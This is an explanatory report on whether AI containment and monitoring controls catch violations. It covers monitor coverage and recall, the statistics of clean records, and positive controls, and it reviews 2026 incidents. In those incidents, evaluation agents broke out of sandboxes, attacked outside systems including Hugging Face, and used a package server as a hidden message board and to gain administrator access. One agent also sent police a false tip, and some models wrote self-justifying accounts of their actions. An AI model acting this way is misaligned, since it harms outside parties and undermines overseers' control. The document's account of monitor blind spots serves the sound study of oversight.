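# Testing Whether AI Containment and Monitoring Controls Detect Violations

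## How AI activity is contained and monitored, and what the logs record

A containment control is a technical limit on what an AI system can reach or change, such as a network block. A monitoring control is a person or program that reviews the system's actions or reasoning and raises an alert. Developers apply both mainly to AI agents, which are language models connected to software tools so that they can run commands, edit files and start other programs over many steps without anyone approving each one. A violation is any action by the AI system that the stated limits forbid, even if it is harmless or goes unnoticed. A developer has a clean record for a given period if the controls logged no violations during it.

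Much of this activity takes place inside AI companies. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving outside evaluators employee-like access to these companies. It warns that internal agents may run with fewer guardrails than public products. These agents may also have access to production code and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and may be able to launch training runs.

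### One agent and the controls around it

Suppose an engineer asks an agent to make a slow data-processing program run faster. The agent works in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment that holds a copy of the program, some test data and little else. It reads the code, writes a change, runs the tests, compares the timings and tries again, perhaps several hundred times in an afternoon. The engineer looks only at the finished program.

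Network limits determine which outside machines, if any, the sandbox can contact during this task. Permissions govern individual actions. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which the system blocks disallowed actions and asks the user to approve sensitive ones. The agent also holds credentials, the keys and tokens for other systems, which should give it access only to what the task needs.

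An automated monitor is often a second language model that examines the agent's commands and their results. Where it can, it also examines the chain of thought, the reasoning that the agent writes out as it works. Some monitors judge one action at a time. OpenAI found this too narrow for agents that run for hours or days, because each step can look acceptable while the whole sequence has a result nobody would have approved. Its newer monitor examines the whole run so far, and can pause the session and alert the user. Human responders read the alerts and decide how to respond.

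AI labs arrange their monitors in at least two ways, according to *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026). In one, a single highly capable model monitors almost all the traffic from internal coding agents, and the small unmonitored remainder comes mostly from custom-built or local setups. In the other, the monitoring has two layers, and one version of the first-layer monitor receives only the agent's output, without the prompt that led to it, so it cannot check whether the user asked for the action.

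### What the log holds

These controls depend on a written record. *SoK* (2026), a survey of how attackers can exploit AI agents, lists what an agent's log should contain: the prompts, the documents the agent retrieved, every tool call, the permission system's decisions, the costs, and identifiers with synchronised timestamps, so an investigator can put events on different machines in order. The log should be append-only and tamper-evident, meaning that programs can add entries but any later change is detectable.

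For tool calls, the survey recommends storing the tool's name together with hashes of its inputs and results. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a piece of data. An investigator can use it to confirm that a stored file is the one the agent handled, but can't tell from the hash alone what the command did. A log can therefore be adequate for an audit and still give a monitor too little information. Monitors also benefit from seeing the agent's reasoning. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that access to it raised monitors' average catch rate from 52% to 80%, as Charnock and colleagues report. An OpenAI developer post on long-running agents also lists agent identity as a control. Without it, several agents may share one account, and the log will record their actions without showing which agent took each one.

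Companies' public commitments are looser than this. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) reviewed AI developers' published safety frameworks and found that many mention logs of prompts, model calls and infrastructure changes. About half described a dedicated incident response process, with teams to review alerts. The companies may do more in practice than their published policies describe.

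The activity log is supposed to record everything the agent did, and a separate list of violations contains only the actions that a control flagged. A clean record means that this list is empty, but the activity log may still contain a forbidden action that no one has read.

### Five steps from a violation to a stop

Return to the agent and its slow program. An administrator has by mistake left another team's folder open to the sandbox. The rules of the task put that folder off limits, and the agent copies a file from it. For the controls to deal with this, five things have to happen in order:

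1. The run is among those that the monitoring control examines.
2. The copying of the file appears in the record that the monitor works from.
3. The monitor flags it.
4. Whoever receives the alert, person or program, correctly judges it to be a real violation.
5. Someone or something stops the activity, and it does stop.

Coverage can fail because some traffic is exempt or because a sorting rule sends risky work to a weaker monitor. METR spent three weeks testing part of Anthropic's internal monitoring in early 2026 and found that it missed all calls to subagents (helpers that an agent starts for part of its task), according to Charnock and colleagues. Logging can fail even where coverage is complete. METR and Redwood Research, a research group that works on controlling AI systems, estimated that about 10% of the agents' activity in a July 2026 incident at OpenAI was missing from the transcripts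 because of container resets and runs that ended early. Even with a complete record, a monitor can mistake a violation, such as a forbidden file copy, for ordinary work.

Even after an alert, a violation may go unaddressed. A later filter may discard the flagged run before anyone looks at it, or a tired reviewer may close it as a false alarm. Anthropic has acknowledged that it has not extensively evaluated the summarising and human-review stages of its own monitoring. Many monitors also review transcripts only after the fact, too late to stop a file from being copied. The response also has to fit the case. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) recommends a scale that rises with severity, from extra logging through pausing, human confirmation and blocking to isolating the system. The *SoK* survey adds that responders should preserve the session's state for investigation while cutting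 off its credentials and network access.

These failures leave very different traces. If the reviewer misjudges the alert, the alert itself still exists and an auditor can reopen it. If the stop comes too late, the timestamps show by how much. But if the monitor never examined the run, or the log lacks the event, or the monitor examined the event and passed it, there is no alert at all. The developer's list of violations then looks exactly as it would if the agent had never touched the folder. (A filter that deletes flags without keeping them has the same effect, even though the monitor did its part.)

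### Coverage, recall and false alarm rate

Three measures describe how well the early steps work. Coverage is the share of all AI activity that the monitoring control examines. Recall is the share of violations that the control flags, and the false alarm rate is the share of permitted activity that it flags. Both are calculated here from examined activity only. The table applies the three measures to 1,000 agent runs, using invented numbers.

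| | Runs with a violation | Runs without | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examined and flagged | 15 | 44 | 59 |
| Examined, not flagged | 5 | 836 | 841 |
| Not examined | 5 | 95 | 100 |
| Total | 25 | 975 | 1,000 |

The monitor examined 900 of the 1,000 runs, a coverage of 90%. Twenty of those 900 runs contained a violation, and the monitor flagged 15 of them, a recall of 75%. It also flagged 44 of the 880 examined runs that contained no violation, a false alarm rate of 5%.

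In this example, the monitor caught 15 of the 20 violations in the 900 examined runs, a recall of 75%. Another 5 violations occurred in the 100 runs that nobody examined, so the monitor caught 60% of all violations. Multiplying coverage (90%) by recall gives 67.5%, which is too high because violations were more common in the unexamined runs. Coverage measures the share of activity examined, regardless of its risk. Charnock and colleagues observe that OpenAI's chain-of-thought monitors did not run on the cybersecurity evaluations from which the July 2026 incident arose, although OpenAI had reported that less than 0.1% of traffic fell outside its monitoring.

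Of the 59 alerts in the table, 44 are false. Although the false alarm rate sounds low, reviewers get about three false alerts for every real one because permitted runs are so much more common than violations. A developer can make the monitor more sensitive to catch some of the five violations it missed, but this would lengthen the review queue and quite possibly lead reviewers to make more mistakes.

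Runs with gaps in the log are harder to classify. If the decisive action is missing from the transcript, the run belongs in the second row, because the monitor examined the incomplete transcript and found nothing wrong. A recall test that uses only complete transcripts will not count these misses, so it will somewhat overstate the monitor's recall.

With real runs instead of an invented example, a developer can fill in only part of this table. The developer can count the alerts, and reviewers can sort them into real and false. But nobody knows how the other 941 runs divide between the two columns until someone checks them.

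### The model, the barrier and the detector

Charnock and colleagues propose that outside evaluators separately assess three areas of an AI system's safety that people often conflate: model alignment (whether the model tends to break rules), security controls (whether the barrier around it holds), and monitoring (whether anyone would notice a breach).

Testers measure how often a model breaks rules by giving it tasks in which doing so would help. They test the sandbox by instructing a capable model to try to escape. To test the monitor, they need a violation that they know took place, so they can check whether an alert followed. A good result on one of these tests is easily mistaken for a good result on another. If the model never breaks a rule, even a useless monitor will miss nothing. Withstanding a month of attacks is evidence that a sandbox is strong, but testers must also compare the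 attacks with the alerts to learn whether the monitor works. Charnock and colleagues recommend that evaluators make this comparison to check whether monitors detect attempted and successful escapes, and how long a successful one goes unnoticed.

The separation is not perfect, because the monitor's recall depends partly on the model. A model that writes its intentions into its chain of thought is easier to monitor than one that doesn't. Developers who replace the model may therefore change the monitor's recall, even if they leave the monitor unchanged.

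### How OpenAI combines the layers

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, describes the company's four layers of control: alignment (work to make the model behave as its developers intend), sandboxing, safeguards that block dangerous requests or actions, and monitoring. If one layer fails, another should prevent the harm, reduce it or alert someone who can step in, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026).

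How much OpenAI relies on each layer of protection changes as a model moves from research to employee use and then to public release. During research, it relies more on containment and monitoring because the model has not finished its safety training. It uses three nested barriers: a sandbox that limits the model's permissions, a virtual machine that separates the job from the underlying computer, and a network boundary that cuts the whole cluster off from the internet. OpenAI uses teams of its own models to test these barriers but does not claim that they are impossible to breach, as EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) points out.

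Employees later use the model outside those barriers, where it can reach the internet and the company's Slack messages, source code and infrastructure. Containment restricts the model much less at that stage. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI still monitors all of the model's activity, especially for data leaving the company. After public release, investigators also review past usage for signs of misuse or misbehaviour, and can connect evidence from several accounts.

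OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes monitoring that runs in stages. Small classifiers inspect the model's internal activity at every token, the word or word fragment that a model produces at each step. They pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which use more computing power and examine the agent's actions, its available reasoning and the full sequence of events. The system pages the safety, security and research teams about any likely breach of a critical security boundary. If they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the flag is false, they are expected to pause the work. OpenAI says the monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), which also covers the company's tests of the system, divides it into activation probes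 (the small classifiers), a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent, an automated investigation and a human response.

If the investigators receive only what the probes pass on, the whole system's recall can be no higher than the probes' recall, because the investigators never see the violations that the probes miss. The later stages can reduce false alarms, but they can also dismiss real violations that the probes caught.

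OpenAI's *Control Room* describes the last component, a system that tracks every research job that uses a model. The Chinese news site 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026) explains that the monitor stops a job by sending its identifier to this system, which then refuses the job's next request for model output. The refusal takes effect within 35 seconds of the instruction, but a person or automated system may not decide to stop the job until long after the violation began.

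Some of these rules favour stopping when in doubt. An alert that nobody can clear leads to a pause. If a research model reaches the internet and the monitors detect it, the pause is automatic. If Control Room goes down, frontier research models stop producing output, and researchers will notice quickly because their jobs no longer run. A broken monitor is harder to spot because it produces no alerts, and a working monitor may also produce none on a day without violations.

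## What zero recorded violations can and cannot prove

A record of zero violations can mean that the agents broke no rules, that a working monitor happened to miss the few violations there were, or that the monitor cannot detect violations. Judging how much the record proves requires calculating how probable each explanation is.

### The chance of a clean record

Suppose a developer completes N agent runs, each with the same small probability p of containing a violation. The monitoring control examines a share c of the runs (its coverage) and flags a share r of the violations in them (its recall). For a run to add an entry to the list of violations, the violation has to happen, the monitor has to examine that run, and the monitor has to flag it. The probability of all three is pcr, so the expected number of entries over N runs is Npcr. If the runs are independent, the chance of a clean record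 is

(1 − pcr)^N ≈ e^(−Npcr).

If agents complete 100,000 runs and commit a violation in one of every 10,000, they commit about ten violations. With 80% coverage, the monitor examines about eight of the runs that contain them. At 50% recall, the developer should expect four recorded violations, and the chance of seeing none is about 2%. At 5% recall, the expected number drops to 0.4 and the chance of a clean record rises to about 67%. At zero recall, a clean record is certain, even though the agents still committed about ten violations.

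A recall of 50% is not unusually low. *SafetyDrift* (2026) reports that a language model acting as judge caught 52.6% of 38 agent transcripts that contained a violation and also flagged 38.2% of 34 safe ones. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) tested a filter that looked only at content on cases where the agent could not see the facts that made an action forbidden. The filter's recall was between 37% and 44% because its rules fired almost only on explicit cues in the text.

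The formula is a simplification. If violations are more common in the unexamined runs, as in the earlier example of 1,000 runs, c must be the share of violations in examined runs, which is harder to measure than the share of runs examined. Reviewers who wrongly close real alerts lower r, as a weak monitor does.

### What the rule of three bounds

Statisticians have a shortcut for turning a count of zero into an upper limit. Suppose an event has probability q in each of N independent trials and never occurs. The chance of that result is (1 − q)^N. Setting it to 5% gives the largest q that is still reasonably compatible with seeing nothing:

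(1 − q)^N = 0.05, so N ln(1 − q) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small q, ln(1 − q) is close to −q, so q ≈ 3/N, which is known as the rule of three. If the true rate were above 3/N, at least 95% of such series would contain an event. *Sample Size for Pilot Studies and Precision Driven Experiments* (2017) describes the same reasoning in animal facilities, where staff test N animals and accept that an infection is rare if none of them has it. Drug regulators also use the rule when no cases of a side effect appear in a trial, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, which traces discussion of the rule in the medical literature back to 1975.

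By this rule, 100,000 clean runs give a limit of 3 in 100,000. That limit applies to pcr, the probability of a recorded violation. The limit on p, which measures how often the agents break rules, is 3/(Ncr) and depends heavily on recall. The table keeps coverage at 80%.

| Recall | Upper limit on p after 100,000 clean runs | Clean runs needed for a limit of 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 in 24,000 | 42,000 |
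| 0.5 | 1 in 13,000 | 75,000 |
| 0.05 | 1 in 1,300 | 750,000 |
| 0 | none | no number is enough |

A developer who does not know r cannot rule out the last row, so the clean record sets no limit on p. Ten million more clean runs would not change this. Similarly, when a medical trial reports no side effects, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* tells reviewers to ask how thoroughly the investigators looked for them, as well as how many patients they followed and for how long.

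Even a measured recall is uncertain, which makes the limit on p uncertain too. The *SafetyDrift* judge's recall was 52.6%, with a 95% interval from 37% to 68%. If that judge were the monitor and recorded no violations in 100,000 runs, the upper limit on p would lie somewhere between 1 in 18,000 and 1 in 10,000. A cautious developer would use the higher rate, 1 in 10,000.

A monitor's average recall can also hide a type of violation that it never detects. A monitor that catches every attempt to reach the internet but never catches misuse of a colleague's credentials has 50% recall on a test set with equal numbers of each. If it records no violations, that is strong evidence that there were no attempts to reach the internet, but no evidence about whether credentials were misused.

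### The chance that the detector is blind

Suppose that violations do occur in 1 run out of 10,000, and that the developer initially gives a 20% chance to the detector being blind (r = 0) and an 80% chance to it having a recall of 50%. A blind detector always produces a clean record, and the working one does so about 1.8% of the time. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the detector is blind, given a clean record, is

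0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.018) ≈ 0.93.

The clean record has raised the probability of a blind detector from 20% to about 93%.

That calculation assumes that violations occur, which a real developer usually can't do. Suppose instead that the developer thinks it equally likely that violations occur at this rate or that they never occur. After 100,000 clean runs, the probability that there are no violations rises from 50% to 82%, while the probability that the detector is blind rises from 20% to 33%. So the clean record is evidence of good behaviour.

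Further clean runs fairly soon stop adding much evidence, though. They make it ever less likely that violations occur and the detector works. The two remaining explanations are that no violations occur or that the detector is blind to them, and either would always produce a clean record. However many runs the developer adds, the probability of no violations never exceeds 83%. Reaching 95% from even odds would require a prior chance of blindness of about 5% or less, and the developer can only justify that figure by testing the detector.

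*Too good to be true* (Gunn et al., 2016) analyses the same problem for police line-ups. It assumes that a small share of line-ups are biased, so that witnesses pick the suspect 90% of the time whether or not the suspect is guilty. If 1% of line-ups are biased and the prior odds of guilt are even, no number of unanimous witnesses can establish guilt with 95% certainty. Past a certain point, each further witness who agrees makes guilt less likely. Even if only one line-up in 10,000 is biased, ten witnesses who agree are weaker evidence than three. This is because witnesses in an unbiased line-up often fail to recognise a guilty suspect, so a long run of unanimous identifications is more typical of a biased one.

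For AI monitoring, the closest parallel is a record without any alerts, even false ones. The monitor in the 1,000-run example raised 44 false alerts. If a monitor like that raises none over a similar number of runs, it has almost certainly stopped working. Regular false alerts prove that the monitor is running, but not that it recognises violations.

Is a 20% chance of blindness too pessimistic? Wu (2026), in *Mechanizing the User's Eye*, describes an AI agent system in daily use in which 67 automated checks had been running on empty text for months. Wu then built an observer to catch cases where the system had turned an internal error into plausible but false output. For five days this observer scanned three disabled jobs while its log reported success. These were ordinary software failures, in a system whose owner was actively looking for them. (Some AI developers also discovered in 2026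 that their controls had missed violations.)

Wu had committed in advance to treating a quiet period as absence of evidence. When the observer raised no flags during 12 days of live operation, Wu reported its precision (the share of its flags that were correct) as undefined rather than claiming "no false positives", because there were no flags to assess. In offline tests, the observer caught all six past failures that Wu had designed it around, but none of four new kinds of failure.

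### Zero violations in 125,112 decisions

In *No Decision Without a Record* (November 2026), Shaw reports zero violations across an unusually large number of trials and is careful about what that result means. The study tests Oathpost, a policy system that decides whether an AI agent may make a given tool call. Before it answers, Oathpost writes each decision to a hash chain, a tamper-evident log in which every entry contains a hash covering the previous one. If Oathpost cannot write the entry, it refuses to give a decision. A "violation" in this study is a faulty record, such as a decision that the agent's software received but that is missing from the log. The experiment tests the logging that a monitor depends on, not whether an AI system can break out of containment.

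Shaw injected 13 types of fault, including crashes, freezes, network cuts and full storage. There were five runs for each type and five without faults, 70 in all. Each run lasted 75 seconds at about 30 requests per second, and the fault was active from the 20th second to the 40th in most runs. The requesting software kept its own record of every answer, and a separate checker compared this record with the log. Of 155,946 requests, 125,112 received a decision. The checker found that the log had no missing decisions, no duplicate entries and no entries without a request.

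If these were 125,112 independent trials, the rule of three would put an upper bound of 0.0024% on the violation rate. Shaw gives this figure but rejects it. Decisions were at risk of going missing mainly in the few hundred milliseconds around the start or end of a fault, so the thousands that Oathpost returned while everything worked normally were at almost no risk. The relevant sample size is the number of fault events, which was five for each fault type, or fifteen for the type in which Shaw killed the decision service three times in each run.

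Shaw does not calculate a limit on that basis. Five trials are too few for the 3/N shortcut, but solving (1 − q)^5 = 0.05 exactly gives q ≈ 45%. If a database crash caused Oathpost to lose a decision 45% of the time, five crashes would still have a 5% chance of showing no loss. For the fault type with fifteen events, the limit is about 18%. Pooling all 75 events would lower it to about 4%, but this assumes that every type of fault is equally likely to cause a loss, even though faults such as a full disk and a frozen cache have little in common.

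This kind of dependence is common in clustered data. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) gives the effective sample size as N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ), where N is the total number of observations, m is the number per cluster, and ρ is the correlation within a cluster. With 600 segments of brain recordings, 20 from each person, and a correlation of 0.6, the segments provide about as much information as 48 independent ones. Agent runs also cluster, so a thousand attempts at one task by one model in one sandbox configuration are much closer to a single experiment than to a thousand independent ones.

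Putting the effective sample size of 48 into the rule of three is a mistake. The effective sample size formula describes how precisely one can estimate an average, but the chance of seeing only zeros depends on more than the average and the correlation. *Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* (2026) proves this with two cases that can be read as detectors. Both succeed in 10% of attempts on average, with a correlation of 0.1 between attempts on the same target. The first has some chance against every target, so with enough attempts it finds them all. The second has no chance against 47% of targets, so the share it finds levels off at 53%. Substituting the effective sample size predicts 65%, which is wrong for both. Counting only the independent clusters, as Shaw does with fault events, is cruder but safer.

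### The positive control

Shaw's checker might have found no violations because it could not detect them. To rule this out, Shaw ran a positive control, a test on a case known to contain a violation. Shaw repeated the database crash but weakened one setting so that the database confirmed each entry before it was safely on disk. According to the database's documentation, a crash under this setting can destroy entries that the database has already confirmed.

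In five runs under the weakened setting, the checker found seven lost decisions, at least one in each run, whereas it had found none in five runs under the normal setting. If the setting made no difference, the probability of all five runs with losses being the weakened ones would be 1 in 252. The log's integrity check passed in all five weakened runs because the lost entries were the newest ones, so the remaining chain was shorter but intact. The integrity check therefore has a recall of zero for this kind of loss, and an operator who relied on it would have recorded no violations after any of the crashes.

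A positive control changes the Bayesian calculation because one detection rules out r = 0 for that kind of violation. By the same arithmetic as before, five detections out of five imply, with 95% confidence, that the checker finds a loss after at least 55% of such crashes. A precise estimate of recall needs many more known cases of many kinds, which developers obtain by planting harmless violations.

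Shaw ran a control for missing decisions, but not for duplicate entries, entries without a request or broken chains. Nobody has seen the checks for those three detect an error, so their zeros are weaker evidence. Shaw also built the system and the checker, ran everything on one laptop, did not test power loss, and assumed that every tool call goes through Oathpost. If an agent can bypass Oathpost, coverage is below 100% and the log will not show the missing calls. Shaw acknowledges these limits and calls for tests with planted errors of the other kinds and an independent replication.

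An entry in the log also does not prove that the action took place. Oathpost recorded 287 decisions for requests that never got an answer. Another 4,548 decisions arrived more than two seconds after the request, after the standard client software would have timed out. In a separate test of 17,810 calls through that software, under three types of fault, no call that required permission ran without a recorded permission.

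Wu also took each of the six past failures that the observer caught, switched off the one rule meant to catch it, and ran the case again. All six then went undetected, which confirmed that the detections came from those rules. Wu treats a rule as dead code if switching it off makes no difference.

### When a clean record is informative

Epidemiologists have to decide when a disease is gone from a region using only a series of negative tests. Meletis, Conrady and colleagues (2024), in a review of ways to show that a population is free of an infection, describe this as "quantifying the evidence of absence from the absence of evidence". The usual method is to choose a design prevalence, a low level of infection that the surveillance should be able to detect, and calculate how likely the negative results would be if the infection were present at that level. An AI developer can likewise choose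 a violation rate and calculate how likely zero recorded violations would be if violations occurred at that rate.

The simplest version of the method assumes a perfect test, an equal risk of infection for everyone and an equal chance of being tested. Meletis and colleagues note that these assumptions usually fail. Unequal risk can be useful, because testing the groups at highest risk makes a negative result more informative. Similarly, a developer learns more from monitoring agents that hold powerful credentials than from monitoring the same number of agents that can do little harm.

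*Sub-national modelling of surveillance sensitivity to inform declaration of disease elimination* (Nightingale, Pham-Minh and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to polio in Nigeria. It split detection into steps, much as one can for an AI violation. The infection has to cause paralysis, which about 1 in 200 infections does. Then someone has to report the case, a health worker has to collect a usable sample, and the laboratory has to find the virus. Wastewater testing is a second way to detect the virus. The paper's formula for the chance of at least one detection is one minus the clean-record formula.

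After 23 months without a detection, the model gave an 85% probability that Nigeria was free of the virus. The virus was still present, and it was detected again in July 2016. By August 2020, after four more years without a detection, the probability was 98%, and officials certified the elimination. These two outcomes do little to validate the model, since either a good model or an overconfident one could produce an 85% forecast that turns out wrong. An earlier model, which had only a crude adjustment for missed cases, did worse. Using data up to March 2015, it gave more than a 99% chance that any surviving virus would show up in a case by the end of that year.

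A clean record from an AI monitor can be informative if the developer knows the monitor's coverage, has measured its recall on the relevant kinds of violation, and has observed enough independent opportunities for a violation. Suppose an agent completes 500 varied tasks, in each of which breaking a rule would have helped it. The monitor covers 95% of them, its measured recall is 80%, and it flags nothing. The upper limit on the violation rate is then 3/(500 × 0.95 × 0.8), or about 0.8% of such tasks. This looks weaker than a limit of 3 in 100,000, but it applies to violations rather than log entries. Adding 100,000 routine runs in which the agent had no reason to break a rule would barely improve it.

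A second monitor helps to the extent that it catches violations the first one misses. Two monitors that each miss 20% of violations will together miss 4% only if their failures are independent. *Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* warns against multiplying the error rates of checkers that share failure modes, and two monitors that read the same incomplete transcript share at least one failure mode.

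## Violations in 2026 that were missed or found late

Between January and July 2026, AI agents at two developers and one government institute broke into or tried to break into outsiders' computer systems. Another agent sent the police a false tip about a murder. The organisations running these agents found out days or months later.

The attacks in the table below all happened during cybersecurity evaluations, in which testers give a model a hacking exercise to measure how much damage it could do. Testers usually switch off some of the public product's safeguards to measure the model's ability without them. The cases are therefore better evidence about the controls on testing than about those on public products. Hugging Face, one of the victims, runs a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. AISI is the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests new models.

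| Violation | Started | Responsible organisation found out | Delay | What led to the discovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: attacks on three organisations | April (the earliest) | 24 July | Up to about three months | A review that followed OpenAI's disclosure |
| Anthropic: a fourth incident | January | August | About seven months | Staff gathering files for an outside investigator |
| OpenAI: breach of Hugging Face | 11 July | 20 July | Nine days | An alert about other activity |
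| AISI: attacks on open-source developers | 25 July | 28 July | About three days | General security monitoring |
| Anthropic: false tip to the police | 18 July | By 7 October | More than two months | Anthropic's own investigation |

### Three incidents in 141,006 Anthropic runs

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had left a test environment and entered Hugging Face's systems. Two days later, Anthropic began searching its stored transcripts for similar incidents. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs and found six in which a Claude model had gained unauthorised access to outside systems. In four of the six, the model attacked the same company and reached a database holding several hundred rows of its production data. In another run, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software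 package, which 15 real systems installed. In the last, an internal research model broke into a company's application and stopped once it concluded that the company was real.

Until that week, Anthropic's records showed no violations in these runs. Its prompts stated that the model had no internet access, but neither Anthropic nor Irregular, the outside firm whose test environment it was using, knew that a misconfiguration had left the connection open. The two victims that Anthropic reached had not noticed the incident either. The automated security systems of PyPI, the public registry that hosted the malicious package, removed it after about an hour. That removal did not lead Anthropic to the incident, which it found only when it reviewed its own transcripts.

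The transcripts contained plenty of evidence. In all four runs against the same company, the model eventually wrote in its reasoning that the target was real. Reviewers found all three incidents within a day of starting. The logging had worked, but nobody had been examining these runs. Anthropic acknowledges that live monitoring would have helped reveal the problem sooner, and that it and Irregular could have reviewed the transcripts or network logs more thoroughly. The belief that the network was closed probably explains some of this, since a developer who thinks a model cannot reach the internet has little reason to check whether it has attacked anyone there.

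Reviewers can also find a violation and misjudge it. On 30 July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, partly because the models kept writing that their surroundings were simulated. Anthropic revised that view in September in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). Its researchers had re-run the models from various points in the transcripts, with altered evidence, and concluded that the models' reasoning was biased towards justifying what they were doing. Anthropic added that it should not have made such strong claims about a model's beliefs based only on what the model wrote. A reviewer makes the same mistake by closing an alert because the transcript contains a plausible excuse.

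### The transcripts that the first search missed

The September assessment also disclosed a fourth incident, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems in January 2026 after it was unable to abort its task. The July review missed this incident because it relied on a search by an AI agent, which overlooked a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. Anthropic had used the agent because there were so many transcripts and it wanted to disclose quickly. Staff noticed the missing set in August, about seven months after the violation, while assembling transcripts for METR, which was preparing an independent investigation.

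The July report's figure of 141,006 counted only the runs that Anthropic had identified as ones where something might have gone wrong, though a reader could easily have taken it for the total. Nobody had measured how complete the list was. Audits, like live monitors, can have incomplete coverage. Anthropic discovered the gap because its staff had to list the files a second time for a different purpose.

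Anthropic then widened its search to roughly 481 million transcripts, including many from evaluations unrelated to cybersecurity, from training environments and from subagents. It first scanned them for signs of internet access, such as web addresses and public IP addresses, and flagged 9.2 million, or about 1.9%. Claude then reviewed the flagged transcripts. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity.

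*Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August, describes a separate search in which Anthropic ran automated monitors over transcripts from recent internal evaluations of unreleased models. Among evaluations run inside its own sandbox tooling, the company found no model that had broken through the sandbox boundary to reach forbidden outside resources. It did find several misconfigured sandboxes that models had made use of, though without compromising anything outside. These smaller findings make the negative result more credible because they show that the monitors could detect at least some irregularities.

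### What finding known cases again proves

The wider scan found all four of the incidents that Anthropic already knew about. That makes them a positive control, like the database crashes in Shaw's experiment, and it rules out the possibility that the scan was blind to everything. If the four were a random sample of the severe violations in the transcripts, finding all of them would imply, with 95% confidence, that the scan's recall was at least 47%, because 0.47^4 ≈ 0.05. Even at that recall, the scan would have had only about a 4% chance of missing every one of five further incidents. So there are probably not many more of the same kind. (Counting seven runs instead of four incidents would raise the minimum recall to 65%, but four of those runs were attempts at one exercise by one model, so they are closer to a single case.)

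But the four were far from a random sample. All happened in exercises from the same outside partner, and in each a misconfiguration had left open an internet connection that should have been closed. Anthropic also knew about all four before it began the wider scan. Wu's observer caught only the kinds of failure it was built around, which is a reason not to generalise from a test like this.

The first stage is suited to violations that involve the internet. If an agent copies a forbidden folder from another team within the company's own network, as in the earlier example, its transcript may contain no public IP address or web address. The first stage would then discard it. About 472 million transcripts never reached the second stage.

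The second stage depends on Claude recognising an attack when it reads about one, and a model's account of its own actions can interfere with that. For example, one of Anthropic's newer monitors accepted Mythos 5's claim that its environment was simulated. Reviewers also can't rely on models to admit to doing harm. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) put several models into simulated replicas of the AISI incident. When a model went ahead with the attack, it had explicitly considered harm to real people or systems in only 11% to 57% of runs, depending on the model.

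Staff found the January incident before Anthropic ran the wider scan, and that discovery prompted the scan. If Anthropic had run the scan before anyone knew about the incident, it could have been a much stronger test, because finding the incident would have shown that the scan could detect a case its designers were unaware of. The scan found no previously unknown violations of comparable severity, but that result is open to the same doubts as any other clean record.

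### OpenAI before the alert of 19 July

According to OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face incident, people and monitoring tools at OpenAI noticed parts of the activity several times before anyone understood how serious it was.

In May, agents in training runs began leaving notes for one another on an internal server that OpenAI had set up to supply them with software packages. By 26 May, some agents had also gained unauthorized internet access. An internal team noticed both at around that time. Yet in early July, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents still did not know about this message board or did not grasp its significance.

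On 27 June, a security monitoring tool raised an alert about an agent probing the internal network. Responders traced the activity to a cybersecurity evaluation whose agents were using the package server as a message board and as a route to other machines. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. The first three steps had worked, and the responders had correctly identified the source, but they underestimated how serious the activity was, so nobody stopped it. The setting may have made the severity harder to judge. AISI said of its own incident that permitted and forbidden behaviour both look like hacking in a hacking exercise (Pignati, 2026, *Not an Isolated Case*).

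Late on 4 July, the agents' heavy use made the server unavailable, and another alert followed on 5 July. This time the responders found an unauthorised account and other changes that pointed to an administrator-level compromise. The agents had first gained that level of access nine days earlier, on 26 June. OpenAI took the server offline, revoked the agents' credentials and introduced new restrictions. It resumed its cybersecurity evaluations on 7 July.

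The next day, agents were on the internet again. Between 11 and 13 July they compromised parts of Hugging Face's production systems. When Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, OpenAI had not linked it to its own models. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a customer, to ask whether the breach had affected its data.

On 19 July, OpenAI received an alert about unusual activity inside its own infrastructure, which eventually led it to link its agents to the attack on Hugging Face. According to OpenAI, the activity had played no part in the attack, and at first nothing suggested a connection. On 20 July, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored outside the company. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials and reported that the name of OpenAI's package server had appeared in its own investigation. OpenAI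 then began shutting down the evaluation and the models involved.

OpenAI took nine days to connect the breach to its agents. By then, 55 days had passed since 26 May, when agents gained forbidden internet access and a team noticed something similar. If the agents had left OpenAI's internal systems alone on 19 July, the company might have learned of the breach from Hugging Face instead. OpenAI accepts in hindsight that some early signals could have led to an earlier response.

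The company also found a longer history of smaller violations when it reviewed millions of stored runs. During one of the training runs behind the main model in the incident, the model had increasingly probed off-limits parts of its environment. It sometimes earned a reward for doing so, which encouraged the behaviour. OpenAI says that, with hindsight, its searches now find a larger share of this kind of conduct. This implies that earlier searches were more likely to miss it.

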